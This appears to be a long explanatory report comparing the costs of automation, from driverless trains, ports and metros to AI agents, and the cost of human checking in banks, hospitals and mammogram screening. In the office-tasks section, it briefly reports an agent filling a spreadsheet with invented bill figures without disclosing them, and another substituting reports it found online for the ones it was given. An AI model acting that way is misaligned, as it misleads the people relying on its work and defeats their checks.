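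The benefits of Rio Tinto's driverless trains have lasted longer than the delay. Rio Tinto says the trains no longer have to stop for driver changes, which used to happen about three times per journey. The company also no longer has to drive crews about 1.5 million kilometers a year to meet their trains. An estimate that counts only drivers' pay would miss these savings.

Rio Tinto hasn't published AutoHaul's yearly saving, so nobody outside the company can calculate its return. If the system replaces 400 drivers who each cost $200,000 a year, it saves $80 million a year. At that rate, recovering the original budget would have taken six and a half years, while recovering the final cost takes almost 12. Because a railway runs for decades, the investment could still pay off despite an overrun that would have made it unprofitable in a vehicle replaced every four years.

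### Container ports

A container terminal looks easy to automate because it is fenced, the boxes come in a few standard sizes, and the machines make short trips all day. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* reports that driverless equipment reduces labor by 50 to 60 percent for each crane that unloads ships, and that one person can supervise three or four of the cranes that stack containers in the yard.

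The financial results were worse. In a 2018 survey, the consulting firm McKinsey asked people in the industry what they had expected from automation and what they got. The first two rows of the table show the results, as quoted by King (2019). The third row combines them, assuming that the cost figures cover running the whole terminal and that productivity means containers moved in a given time.

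| | Expected | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Operating expenses | 25–55% lower | 15–35% lower |
| Productivity | 10–35% higher | 7–15% lower |
| Operating cost per container | 32–67% lower | 0–30% lower |

At the worst end of the reported range, a terminal spends 15 percent less but also moves 15 percent fewer containers, so its cost per container stays the same. At the best end, it saves 30 percent, slightly less than the lowest saving people expected.

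These savings don't count the cost of the machines. According to FreightWaves, McKinsey estimated that a new automated terminal has to cut operating expenses by 25 percent to justify its construction cost, or cut them by 10 percent and raise productivity by 30 percent. Some terminals in the survey reached the 25 percent cut, but lower productivity offset part of the benefit. McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* concludes that their return on investment was below the industry norm.

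McKinsey blamed a shortage of skilled staff, poor data, departments that worked separately and difficulty handling exceptions. Exceptions are common in a port, such as a late ship, an early truck or a container with a damaged corner that the crane can't grip. An experienced crew can deal with many of these on the spot, while an automated crane may stop and wait for someone to take over remotely. If that crane is unloading a ship, the delay holds up the next containers too.

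The survey relied on what people in the industry reported. It is also eight years old, so newer terminals may do better, though later studies don't show that the problem has gone away. The International Transport Forum's *Container Port Automation* (2021) found that automated ports were generally no more productive than conventional ones, and recommended that ports assess the costs and benefits of these projects more carefully.

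The US Government Accountability Office's *Port Infrastructure* (2024) found that all ten of the largest US container ports used some automation, but at many of them this meant automated gates or software for tracking containers. Only four used automated equipment to move cargo. Some people told the auditors that automation had improved safety and efficiency, but one port's automated equipment worked more slowly than conventional equipment.

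Faster cranes don't always save terminals much money, either. A port representative and a terminal operator told GAO that any gain would be lost further along the supply chain unless trucking and warehouses sped up too, S&P Global reports.

The evidence from Los Angeles and Long Beach is harder to interpret because both sides of a labor dispute paid for research. A study for the employers found that automated terminals there processed containers twice as fast. A union-funded study concluded that the terminals handled more cargo because they had grown and taken business from their neighbors, according to APM Research Lab. The union's study also estimated that automation at two terminals had eliminated nearly 5 percent of about 13,000 jobs, SupplyChainBrain reports. Cutting those roughly 650 jobs may have saved the terminals money even if productivity didn't rise.

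Automation also gave ports some benefits that the cost figures may not capture. McKinsey found that automated terminals were safer and more predictable, with fewer disruptions caused by people. An operator that pays high wages, has little land and runs its terminal near capacity could reasonably accept slower cranes in return for these benefits, but it shouldn't automate on the assumption that costs will fall by half.

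### New metros and old ones

Passenger railways have run without drivers for longer than any of these systems. Vancouver's SkyTrain opened in 1985, Line 14 of the Paris Métro in 1998 and the Copenhagen Metro in 2002. Their builders could include platform doors, suitable tunnels and automatic signals from the start.

*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways* (Cohen, Barron and colleagues, 2015) reports that, in metro operators' experience, running trains with no staff on board reduced the number of people needed to operate a line by 30 to 70 percent. The range is wide partly because some operators put more staff in stations. The remaining staff may earn more, so wage costs can fall by less than headcount.

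Converting an old line to driverless trains is much harder to justify. Transport for London (TfL), which runs the London Underground, assessed the idea in 2020 and concluded that it would be poor value for money. Press reports of the assessment put the cost at about £7 billion. Many tunnels are narrow and have no escape walkway, and some platforms are curved, which makes it difficult to fit doors along the edge.

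A rough calculation shows why saved wages can't easily pay for this. If the Underground had 3,500 drivers who each cost £80,000 a year, no longer employing them would save at most £280 million a year. Interest of 3.5 percent on £7 billion would take £245 million of that, leaving £35 million to maintain the new equipment and pay any staff who stayed on the trains.

The case for driverless trains would be stronger if TfL needed new trains and signals anyway, since only the extra cost of making them driverless should count against the saving. TfL could also run trains more often without finding more drivers. But a driverless train with an attendant saves much less than one with no staff on board. London's Docklands Light Railway opened with automatic trains in 1987, and each train still has an attendant who checks tickets, helps passengers and can drive if the system fails.

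Paris shows that an existing metro line can be converted to driverless trains. The Métro's operator, RATP, finished converting Line 1, one of the city's busiest, in 2012, after adding platform doors and new signals while the line stayed open. It moved the line's relatively new trains to another line instead of scrapping them. But Line 1's tunnels are close to the surface, and TfL would face a bigger job on its deep lines, so the Paris result is a poor guide to what London would pay.

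### When the savings arrived

The successful systems use their machines heavily. The $1.5 million of driverless equipment in the mining example costs $25 an hour on a truck that works 6,000 hours a year for ten years. On a quarry truck that works a single shift, or 2,000 hours a year, it costs $75 an hour, as much as a driver on $150,000 a year. The quarry would then lose money if it also paid for a controller or a software update. Similarly, GAO found that foreign ports had adopted more automation than American ones partly because they handle more containers.

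Closed sites help less than one might expect. Container terminals are closed, but their savings have been disappointing. Waymo works on open streets, but needs only about one remote agent on duty for every 43 cars. To reach that point, Waymo had to pay for many years of development, along with permits, recalls and evidence of safety that mines can largely avoid by keeping people away from the trucks. A closed site therefore mainly reduces the cost of making a machine good enough to use. The project can still be expensive, as AutoHaul's budget shows.

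Uniform work seems to matter more, and ports are the best evidence. A haul truck carries one material between a few places, and if a load is late, the next truck can usually wait. A port has to put thousands of different containers in an order that depends on ships, trucks and trains the port doesn't control. The machines can move each container without a driver, but they lose time when people have to sort out interruptions.

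Having many machines per supervisor is useful only if supervision was a large cost. Waymo has far more vehicles per supervisor than an automated port has yard cranes, but remote staff account for only 6 percent of the estimated cost of a mile in one of its Jaguars. Doubling the number of cars per agent would save about 4 cents a mile, while returning to the previous quarter's share of empty miles would save about four times as much per ride. The ratio matters a great deal on the Docklands Light Railway, where having an attendant on every train uses much of the labor that automation could have saved.

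The purchase cost is easier to recover when a machine stays in service for many years, provided the owner doesn't have to rebuild everything around it. Metro lines and ore railways last for decades. If a $175,000 Jaguar lasted two years instead of four, its purchase cost would double to $1.46 a mile, and each ride would cost about $18, more than the estimate for a human driver. Cruise's cars were a worse case, since many had carried passengers for only a year or two when the company took them off the road.

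## Does an AI agent cost less to run than the person whose work it does?

Unlike a robotaxi company, which has to buy a car before it can save a driver's wage, most users of AI agents buy no machine. They pay the model's provider by the token, a piece of text about as long as a short word. When an agent completes a task, the token charge is usually a small fraction of what a person would cost. The full cost of each finished task is less clear, because the company also pays for setup and failed attempts.

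### Three versions of the claim

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted in a June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, that "the cost of intelligence should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity." He was describing a future in which machines help to build data centers, so this isn't an estimate for any agent on sale today.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, priced existing agents and found that they "cost 90.4-96.2% less than humans". A 2026 reanalysis of benchmark data found that leading models complete software tasks near the limit of their ability for about 3 percent of the human cost, or 97 percent less, and concluded that companies could profitably automate many of these tasks.

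| Version | Computing cost | Failed attempts | Setup | Human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman's forecast | Mainly electricity, in the long run | No | No | No |
| Wang and colleagues | Charges for using the model | Charges for the attempt, but not for redoing the work | No | No |
| 2026 reanalysis | Charges for using the model | Only in a separate check | No | No |

Human checking can cost far more than the computing, but the computing cost is itself in dispute.

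### Ord's hourly rates

The dispute is about data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long people take) that it completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons have been growing exponentially for years. In December 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord asked in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* whether the cost of reaching them was growing even faster.

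Ord defined an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at its time horizon, divided by the length of that horizon. If an agent has a two-hour horizon and completing a two-hour task costs $20, its hourly cost is $10. The hours are the time a person would need for the task, however fast the agent runs, so the rate can be compared with a wage.

To estimate these rates, Ord used a METR chart showing how each model's horizon grows as its budget per task increases. Most of the curves rise steeply and then level off. He marked two points on each:

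- The "sweet spot" is where the hourly cost is lowest.
- The "saturation point" is where spending 10 percent more lengthens the horizon by only 1 percent.

At the task lengths where they were cheapest per hour, the models cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to $40 for OpenAI's o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. The rates were much higher near the models' limits. The last column of this table is the budget per task, which is Ord's hourly rate multiplied by the horizon.

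| | Time horizon | Hourly cost | Implied budget per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, smaller budget | 45 minutes | $13 | about $10 |
| GPT-5, larger budget | 2 hours | $120 | $240 |
| o3, full horizon | 1.5 hours | $350 | $525 |

Models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour, at both the sweet spots and the saturation points. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. If they are, the newest agents would be too expensive to use at their full horizons when first released, and practical use would fall further and further behind METR's trend.

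Ord acknowledged that his analysis covered few models and that he didn't calculate the strength of the correlation or plot hourly cost against release date. He also warned against relying heavily on the finding that some agents cost as much as people, because METR had estimated the cost of o3 and GPT-5 from the prices of an older model, o1.

### Why a budget cap inflates the hourly cost

The 2026 reanalysis found a more serious problem. The budget in METR's chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task, and most tasks cost less than that.

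METR estimates an agent's time horizon by giving it tasks of many lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. An agent with a two-hour horizon still completes some eight-hour tasks, and those successes raise the curve and lengthen the horizon. The agent can complete them only if the spending cap is high enough to pay for the work.

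Suppose an agent spends $3 on a typical two-hour task and $40 on an eight-hour one. With a $10 cap per task, it completes none of the eight-hour tasks, and its horizon is an hour and a half. With a $40 cap, it completes a few of them, and its horizon rises to two hours. Ord's method divides $40 by two hours to get $20 an hour. But the agent spends $1.50 an hour on the two-hour tasks and $5 an hour on the eight-hour ones, so $20 an hour overstates the cost of both.

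GPT-5's results show the same pattern. Once its spending cap passed $10, its time horizon grew mostly because it succeeded on tasks of four to 16 hours. Yet the one- to two-hour tasks it completed had a median cost of only $1.29.

The reanalysis therefore used individual attempts. For each model, it selected successful attempts on tasks between 0.79 and 1.29 times as long as the model's horizon. The cost ratio is the cost of the tokens used, at list price, divided by the cost of paying a person. The median ratio for recent leading models was about 3 percent, or $3.60 an hour if a person costs $120 an hour. The ratio showed no upward trend as horizons grew from minutes to hours.

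Ord's method, with updated prices and a slightly different cutoff, gives $5 to $59 an hour for the same models. These rates are 9 to 64 times the median cost of the successful tasks. Because the error varies so much, it could easily create or hide a trend.

The reanalysis also estimated how fast horizons would grow if companies capped spending on each task at a set fraction of the human cost. With caps from a quarter down to one thirty-second of that cost, horizons doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, about as fast as with no cap. However, the tighter caps excluded some models.

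The reanalysis is clearly stronger on what a typical completed task costs. It also has better evidence on the trend, because it covers more models and newer ones, while Ord's upward trend depends heavily on the two models that METR had priced as if they were o1.

Ord's claim about the cost of reaching the longest horizons is better supported. An agent needs a large budget to achieve its best score, even if it spends little on most tasks. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) likewise found that much of the progress on difficult benchmarks had been possible only with more expensive models. They also found that the price of any given level of performance was falling by a factor of five to ten a year, while Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, put the factor at about 13. The bills of a company that always wants the best available agent could therefore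 rise even as each older ability gets cheaper.

METR (2026) has since developed a measure closer to what a buyer needs. Its "expenditure horizon" compares agents and people by the money they spend, including wages and the computing used for experiments. Computing is a substantial share of the cost of advanced AI research, whether a person or an agent is in charge. The measure works best when more labor produces steadily better results, and it covers only agents working alone. The Decoder reports that METR's earlier work found people with AI help sometimes did worse than people without it, so the cost of a mixed team can't be inferred from the cost of an agent.

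### Why counting only successes understates the cost

A company pays for an agent's failed attempts as well as its successes, and failures can be expensive because a stuck agent may keep trying until its budget runs out. When the 2026 reanalysis included failures, the median cost ratio rose for o1-preview, o1 and o3, which had high costs on tasks they didn't complete. The ratio hardly changed for most other models.

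The selection of tasks may also make agents look cheaper than they are. Two tasks that each take a person three hours can require very different amounts of computing, and agents probably complete more of the ones that require less. This affects the 3 percent figure more than the trend.

The larger cost comes after the failure, when someone still has to do the work. If the company gives each failed task to a person who does it from scratch, then:

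saving, as a share of the human cost = success rate − cost ratio

Here the cost ratio is an average over all attempts, including failures. At the 50 percent time horizon, a ratio of 3 percent gives a saving of 47 percent. If failures raised the average ratio to 15 percent, the saving would be 35 percent. At Ord's rate for o3, which is nearly three times an engineer's wage, the company would lose a lot of money.

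When computing is this cheap, the success rate affects savings much more than the price does. Halving a 3 percent cost ratio saves another 1.5 percent of the human cost, while raising the success rate from 50 to 60 percent saves another 10 percent. The formula assumes that failures do no damage and that the company can recognize them at no cost. It also leaves out the value of unfinished work that a person can use, so the true saving could be higher or lower.

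Retrying a failed task is cheap at these prices, but it helps less when an agent keeps failing the same tasks, as happened on the customer-service test that Ghosh and colleagues described.

### Office tasks at $25 each

Wang and colleagues compared agents with people on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, such as checking attendance records or designing a company's web page. They hired three freelancers for each task, 48 in all, through the website Upwork, and ran four agents on the same tasks. The cost comparison covers only two of the agents, both built on OpenHands, a free program for building agents.

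| | Average cost per task | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers | $24.79 | |
| OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4 | $2.39 | 90.4% less |
| OpenHands with GPT-4o | $0.94 | 96.2% less |

These are averages over all the tasks, including those the agents got wrong. The researchers scored quality with programs that checked the work at several stages of each task. By that measure, the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5 percent lower than the freelancers'. The checks may have missed some good work by the freelancers, who often formatted documents more carefully or designed web pages that also worked on phones.

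Some failures were hard to spot. One agent couldn't read the numbers in images of bills, so it put plausible made-up ones in a spreadsheet without saying they were invented. Another couldn't extract figures from the company reports it had been given, so it searched for reports online instead. An employer that checked only that a file had arrived would have counted both tasks as savings.

If freelancers had to redo a third to a half of the tasks given to the $2.39 agent, the saving by the formula above would be about 40 to 57 percent instead of 90. That is still large, and the best models of late 2026 should fail less often than GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, which are well behind them. But three freelancers per task is a small sample, and a freelancer's fee differs from the cost of an employee.

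The agents also worked in a test environment where the researchers had already set up the files and software. A company has to connect an agent to its own systems, decide what the agent may change, write instructions and test it on old cases. If this setup cost $100,000 (an invented figure) and the agent saved $22.40 a task, the difference between the two prices, the company would recover the money after about 4,500 tasks. If freelancers had to redo half the tasks, the average saving would fall to about $10 a task, and the company would need about 10,000 tasks to recover the setup cost.

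The setup cost would be negligible for a bank that handles a million similar requests a year. An office that handles 500 would need 20 years to recover it, and would have to pay part of it again whenever the provider retired the model.

### OpenAI's AI bill

OpenAI's researchers can use AI agents almost without limit. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how much they use coding agents and how well those agents perform. In October 2026 the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Over 250 working days that would be $600,000 a year. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users reached $23,000 a day.

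The agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. Dividing the median spending by this average gives roughly $53 per hour of agent time. This rate can't be compared directly with a wage, because an agent may do a day's work in an hour or spend the hour on something useless.

OpenAI estimates that its agents completed, without human intervention, 46 percent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. Better models probably explain part of the increase, but researchers also changed which tasks they gave to agents. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI's previous report, in September, left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success charts. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours at that time had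 needed at least one human intervention.

If a person had to redo every failure from scratch, a 46 percent success rate would limit the saving on two- to four-hour tasks to 46 percent, even if computing were free. Success also varied widely by type of work, with the agents succeeding at 79 percent of checks on training runs but only 25 percent of complex tasks involving the code that runs finished models.

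Whether $2,400 a day is good value depends on what the researchers would have produced without the AI. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would give up, hypothetically, for three months' access to its best agents, and the median answer was 40 percent. This could mean that six people with agents are worth as much as ten without. At $2,400 each, the six would use $14,400 of AI a day in place of four colleagues, so the trade would break even if each colleague cost $3,600 a day, or about $900,000 a year.

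OpenAI's researchers may well cost that much, and the company presumably pays less than list price to run its own models. Few other employers could make the same trade. Replacing four engineers who each cost $120 an hour, or $960 a day, would save $3,840 a day, about a quarter of the AI bill.

This is compatible with a cost ratio of 3 percent because the agents do so much extra work. More than two thirds of the researchers had at least four agents running at once at their daily peak. OpenAI would not have hired people for much of that work, just as the Air Force would not have bought as many hours of surveillance from crewed aircraft. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the researchers' spending has recently doubled about every month. An agent can therefore cost far less than a person for each task while the company's total spending on research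 rises.

### What employers have saved

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, has published more about its savings than most employers. In February 2024 it said that an AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer service chats in its first month and done work equivalent to that of 700 full-time staff. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit that year.

The 700 figure is Klarna's workload expressed as a number of staff, not a count of people who left. A better measure is Klarna's customer service spending per transaction, which it said had fallen by about 40 percent in the two years to early 2025. This is actual spending rather than a forecast, but cheaper contractors or simpler transactions would also lower it, and Klarna didn't publish enough to separate these effects.

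In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human, but kept its AI assistant. In November 2025 it said the assistant was doing the work of 853 staff and had saved $60 million. Klarna seems to have kept most of the saving and spent some of it on restoring service quality.

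Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, said in 2025 that AI agents had let him reduce his customer support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000 "because I need less heads". These figures count jobs in one department, and Salesforce said it had moved hundreds of the affected staff to other work. The company saves their pay only if it would otherwise have hired someone else for their new jobs. Salesforce also sells these agents, so it has a reason to publicize their success, and it is hard to determine what it would have paid for them as an ordinary customer.

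The clearest reversal was at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which announced in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing an AI system to answer calls. The bank said the system had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The staff union said calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank apologized and said it still needed the jobs.

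Even the bank's own figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week only weakly supported the cuts. That is about nine calls per working day for each of the 45 people, and call center staff commonly answer several times that many. Unless the calls were unusually long, the reduction would have justified far fewer than 45 job losses. The bank had measured the calls it thought the software had removed, but it also needed to know how much work was left.

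None of these employers seems to have published a full account that subtracts software fees, setup and the cost of mistakes from the wages saved. The best-measured result from customer service comes from an AI tool that suggested replies to workers but didn't replace them. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied more than 5,000 support workers at a software company that introduced the tool gradually, so they could compare workers with and without it. Those with the tool resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average. At that rate, the company could have handled the same workload with about 13 percent fewer hours of labor, though this doesn't account for the price of the tool.

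## How much of the saving is left when people must check an AI agent's high-stakes work?

If an agent succeeds half the time and its computing costs 3 percent of what a person would cost, it saves 47 percent, provided the company can recognize its failures for free. In high-stakes work, where one error can kill people or cost far more than the task is worth, a company usually has to pay someone to look for failures.

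### The cost of an accepted result

Suppose a person checks every attempt, rejects the failures and has the agent try again until it succeeds. The company pays for computing and checking on each attempt, including the rejected ones. An agent that succeeds half the time needs two attempts per success on average, and one that succeeds 90 percent of the time needs about 1.1. In general:

cost of an accepted result = (computing cost + checking cost) ÷ success rate

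The saving disappears when an accepted result from the agent costs as much as a person would charge to do the task. This happens when the cost of computing and checking each attempt, as a percentage of the person's charge, equals the agent's success rate. If computing costs 3 percent of that charge, checking can cost up to 47 percent when the agent succeeds half the time, and up to 87 percent when it succeeds 90 percent of the time.

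| Checking cost, as a share of doing the task | Saving at 50% success | Saving at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 84% | 91% |
| 20% | 54% | 74% |
| 47% | none | 44% |
| 87% | loss of 80% | none |

Even if computing were free, the two limits would rise only to 50 and 90 percent, so a company that wants to save more should usually try to make checking less expensive. Checking can also cost more than the time it takes suggests, because checkers are often senior. If a reviewer earns twice as much as the person who used to do the task, a check that takes a quarter of the time costs half as much as the task.

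The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, but agents often fail the same tasks repeatedly. A company could instead give each rejected task to a person. The saving is then the success rate minus the computing and checking costs. The break-even points stay the same, but the savings are smaller. If the agent succeeds 50 percent of the time and the checking cost is 20 percent, the company saves 27 percent instead of 54.

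The time needed to check work varies enormously between tasks. A programmer can run a set of tests in minutes on code that took days to write. But one agent that couldn't read images of bills filled a spreadsheet with invented figures. A checker could have caught this only by comparing the figures with the bills, which is most of the original job.

### Errors that checkers miss

Suppose a person charges $500 for a task. An agent succeeds 90 percent of the time, checking each result costs 20 percent of the person's price, and the checker misses one failure in 20. Each accepted result then costs about $127, a saving of about $373, but about one accepted result in 180 is wrong.

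A company with 1,000 of these tasks a year would save $373,000 and accept five or six wrong results. A single wrong result that cost $1 million would cancel out more than two and a half years of savings.

On average, the saving disappears if a wrong result costs more than about $67,500, or 135 times the price of the task. If a person doing the task also got it wrong once in every 500 attempts, the threshold would rise to about $106,000.

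More careful checking reduces these losses but costs more. If doubling the time spent on checking halved the share of failures missed, it would add $111 to the cost of each accepted result. That would be worth paying if a wrong result cost more than about $40,000. Companies with the most at stake therefore have the most reason to check thoroughly, which leaves them with less of the saving.

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (Banerjee, Singh and Bandyopadhyay, 2026) adds compliance and reputational risks to the cost of errors. In the basic version of its model, the whole task goes to either the person or the agent, whichever is cheaper once these risks are included. A small change in the estimated risk can therefore move all the work from one to the other. The risks are inputs to the model, and for rare, expensive errors they are the hardest inputs to estimate.

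### When automation gets cheaper faster than checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the difficulty of checking will get worse as AI improves. Their model gives each task two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task ÷ available computing power and knowledge

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the outcome is known ÷ expert's experience

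Computing power keeps growing, so the first cost falls toward zero for more and more tasks. The second depends on human time and experience, which grow slowly if at all. The time until the outcome is known ranges from milliseconds for an error that stops a program from compiling to years for a venture capital investment.

A company automates a task when the agent costs less than a person's wage, and verifies the result when it can afford to. As computing gets cheaper, more tasks become cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Catalini and colleagues call these tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone".

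Companies may still use agents for these tasks because they keep the saved wages while other people bear some of the damage. In the $500 task, for example, a wrong result might do $10,000 of damage, of which the company pays only $1,000.

| Average cost per task | Checked | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and checking | $127 | $15 |
| Errors, paid by the company | $6 | $100 |
| Errors, paid by others | $50 | $900 |
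| Total for the company | $133 | $115 |
| Total for everyone | $183 | $1,015 |

The company saves $18 by not checking, but everyone together loses more than $800. The company would check if it had to pay for all the damage.

Catalini and colleagues also expect experienced checkers to become scarcer, because people learn to judge work partly by doing it when they are junior, and agents are taking over junior work. They cite a study by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to other workers. This fits the prediction but doesn't yet show a shortage of people able to check agents' work.

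Several of the model's assumptions may not hold. It links the cost of verification to how long the outcome takes to appear, but a computer can check a mathematical proof about a program in far less time than the program might take to fail. Its simplified version also keeps wages and checking budgets fixed, although stricter liability would lead companies to spend more on checking. Catalini and colleagues list better monitoring tools and simulated training for junior staff as ways to keep checking affordable.

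The model also assumes that all human work is productive, but it counts an agent's work only if someone can afford to verify it. Nobody can quickly verify a human investor's choices either, yet firms pay for them because of the investor's track record. If agents only have to match the record of the people they replace, some of the work in the risk zone is no riskier than it is now.

### Deciding which steps need a person

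Pal and Bhattacharya take a more practical approach with the purchasing records they studied. Instead of checking finished work, their system decides at each step whether the agent may act or a person should. The cost of a case is then:

automated steps × agent's cost + escalated steps × person's cost + agent's mistakes × cost of a mistake

The system gives a step to a person if the records contain fewer than 50 examples of the situation, if staff had chosen many different next steps in that situation, or if a lot of money is involved. Pal and Bhattacharya tested this rule on the most recent fifth of the cases, using a simulated agent that always took the step staff had most often taken before. They varied how much past disagreement among staff the rule tolerated.

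The table combines their results with invented prices of $5 for a person's decision and 10 cents for the agent's. Cases averaged about 5.5 decisions each.

| Escalation rule | Decisions by people per case | Agent's mistakes per case | Cost per case before mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything | 5.5 | none | $27.64 |
| Strict | 3.0 | 0.8 | $15.35 |
| Medium | 2.3 | 1.2 | $11.63 |
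| Loose | 1.9 | 1.4 | $9.86 |

At these prices, the loose rule is cheapest if a mistake costs less than about $8, and the strict rule is cheapest if it costs between about $9.50 and $15.50. If a mistake costs more than that, the company should leave every decision to people.

Those thresholds are very low because the simulated agent was crude. Even under the strict rule, its choices matched the staff's only 68 percent of the time. A modern model that can read the invoice should do much better. If it made a tenth as many mistakes, the strict rule would save money as long as each mistake cost less than about $155.

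The test also counted any departure from what staff had done as a mistake, though some departures may have been just as good and some of the staff's choices may have been wrong. The results could change if the people receiving escalated steps made errors, or if an agent could handle rare situations using knowledge from outside the company's records.

An agent that handles most of the steps can still need a person's help in many of the cases. In the full records, the medium rule let the agent handle 72 percent of steps, but only half of the cases could run from start to finish without a person. In the other half, someone still had to open the file and work out what had happened so far, which may take longer than the decision itself.

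### Oversight at a bank

Human oversight makes up 70 to 75 percent of the variable cost of an agent doing customer service work at a bank, according to McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* (2026). Tokens account for 20 to 25 percent. McKinsey bases these figures on its experience with clients, whose accounts it doesn't publish, and it sells advice on the subject.

Checking can make up a high share of the total cost without being expensive, as with the running costs of drones. If the bank spends $1 on an agent's tokens and $3 on checking its work, and the price of tokens halves, checking rises from 75 to 86 percent of the total, although the bank still spends $3 on it.

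McKinsey also gives the example of opening a bank account, where two to four teams of people oversee five to seven agents. The cost per customer still falls by roughly 80 percent, from about $50–150 to $10–30. McKinsey calls the example illustrative and bases it on standard benchmarks, so the saving is only a projection.

Much of the saving depends on people checking only some of the agent's work. McKinsey expects risk specialists and other experts to review only 10 to 20 percent of an agent's runs when a bank takes on new customers. Reviewing all of them would multiply that labor by five to ten. A bank can accept some unreviewed runs because many mistakes, such as a misspelled address, are cheap to fix later, but a missed case of money laundering is expensive to fix.

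### What hospitals spend on checking

There seems to be no public total for what hospitals spend on monitoring AI tools, only figures for labor at individual hospitals. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, said that auditing two models for fairness and reliability took eight to ten months and 115 hours of work, according to KFF Health News' *Health Care AI, Intended To Save Money*.

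At $150 an hour, 115 hours would cost about $17,000, or less than $9,000 per model. For a tool used on 10,000 patients a year, that is under $1 per patient. The hospital may lose more from the wait of eight to ten months, since it gets no benefit from the tool until it starts using it.

Hospitals also have to keep monitoring a tool after the audit. UW Health in Wisconsin uses dashboards, weekly reviews and a committee from several departments, according to *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment*. The article warns that hospitals that treat this work as general IT overhead may not notice that it takes staff away from other services. *Paying for clinical AI* recommends that hospitals compare tools by full cost, including engineering, validation, monitoring and oversight, as well as any patient data they give the vendor.

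Only 58.1 percent of US hospitals in a 2024 national sample monitored AI tools after introducing them, and most of those hospitals did not check continuously for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*. Hospitals that skip this monitoring will report larger savings, at least until a tool goes wrong.

At Penn Medicine, an algorithm predicted which cancer patients were likely to die soon so that doctors could talk with them about their wishes. KFF Health News reports that the algorithm became about 7 percentage points less accurate during the Covid-19 pandemic and failed hundreds of times to prompt those conversations. Missed conversations like these wouldn't appear in a hospital's budget.

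### Fewer readings of mammograms

The best evidence that AI can reduce expert labor in medicine comes from breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to this process or to one in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. In the AI group, most mammograms were read by only one radiologist, and those with the highest scores were read by two.

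| | Standard reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 40,030 | 40,003 |
| Readings by radiologists | 83,231 | 46,345 |
| Readings per woman | 2.08 | 1.16 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.1 | 6.1 |

Radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers. Because some cancers would never have caused harm, a better test than the number found is how many appear between screenings, since these include the ones that radiologists missed. In the final results, published in 2026, there were 1.55 such cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. These results showed that AI was no worse, which is what the trial was designed to test.

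The financial saving is smaller than 44 percent because the clinic must pay for the AI. If a reading costs $10 and the AI costs $3 per woman (both invented figures), the clinic saves $9.20 per woman on readings and keeps $6.20 after paying for the AI, or about 30 percent of what it originally spent on readings. Monitoring would reduce that further.

A person still read every mammogram, so the trial shows only that AI can replace much of the second reading. American clinics usually have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they couldn't save labor this way.

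Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, came closer to testing AI without that first reader. Two radiologists and an AI system each examined the mammograms of about 55,000 women. The AI alone led to the detection of 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists together. But radiologists discussed every mammogram that a radiologist or the AI had flagged before calling a woman back, so people still made the final decision on those mammograms.

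### Utah's prescribing pilots

In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new prescriptions for acne. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot, which reduces checking by physicians in stages. The last column of the table assumes that a review takes three minutes and a physician costs $200 an hour.

| Stage | Patients | Physicians' review | Review cost per prescription |
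|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two physicians approve each prescription before the patient receives it | $20 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One physician reviews each case afterwards, at least weekly | $10 |
| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | $1, plus the extra cases |

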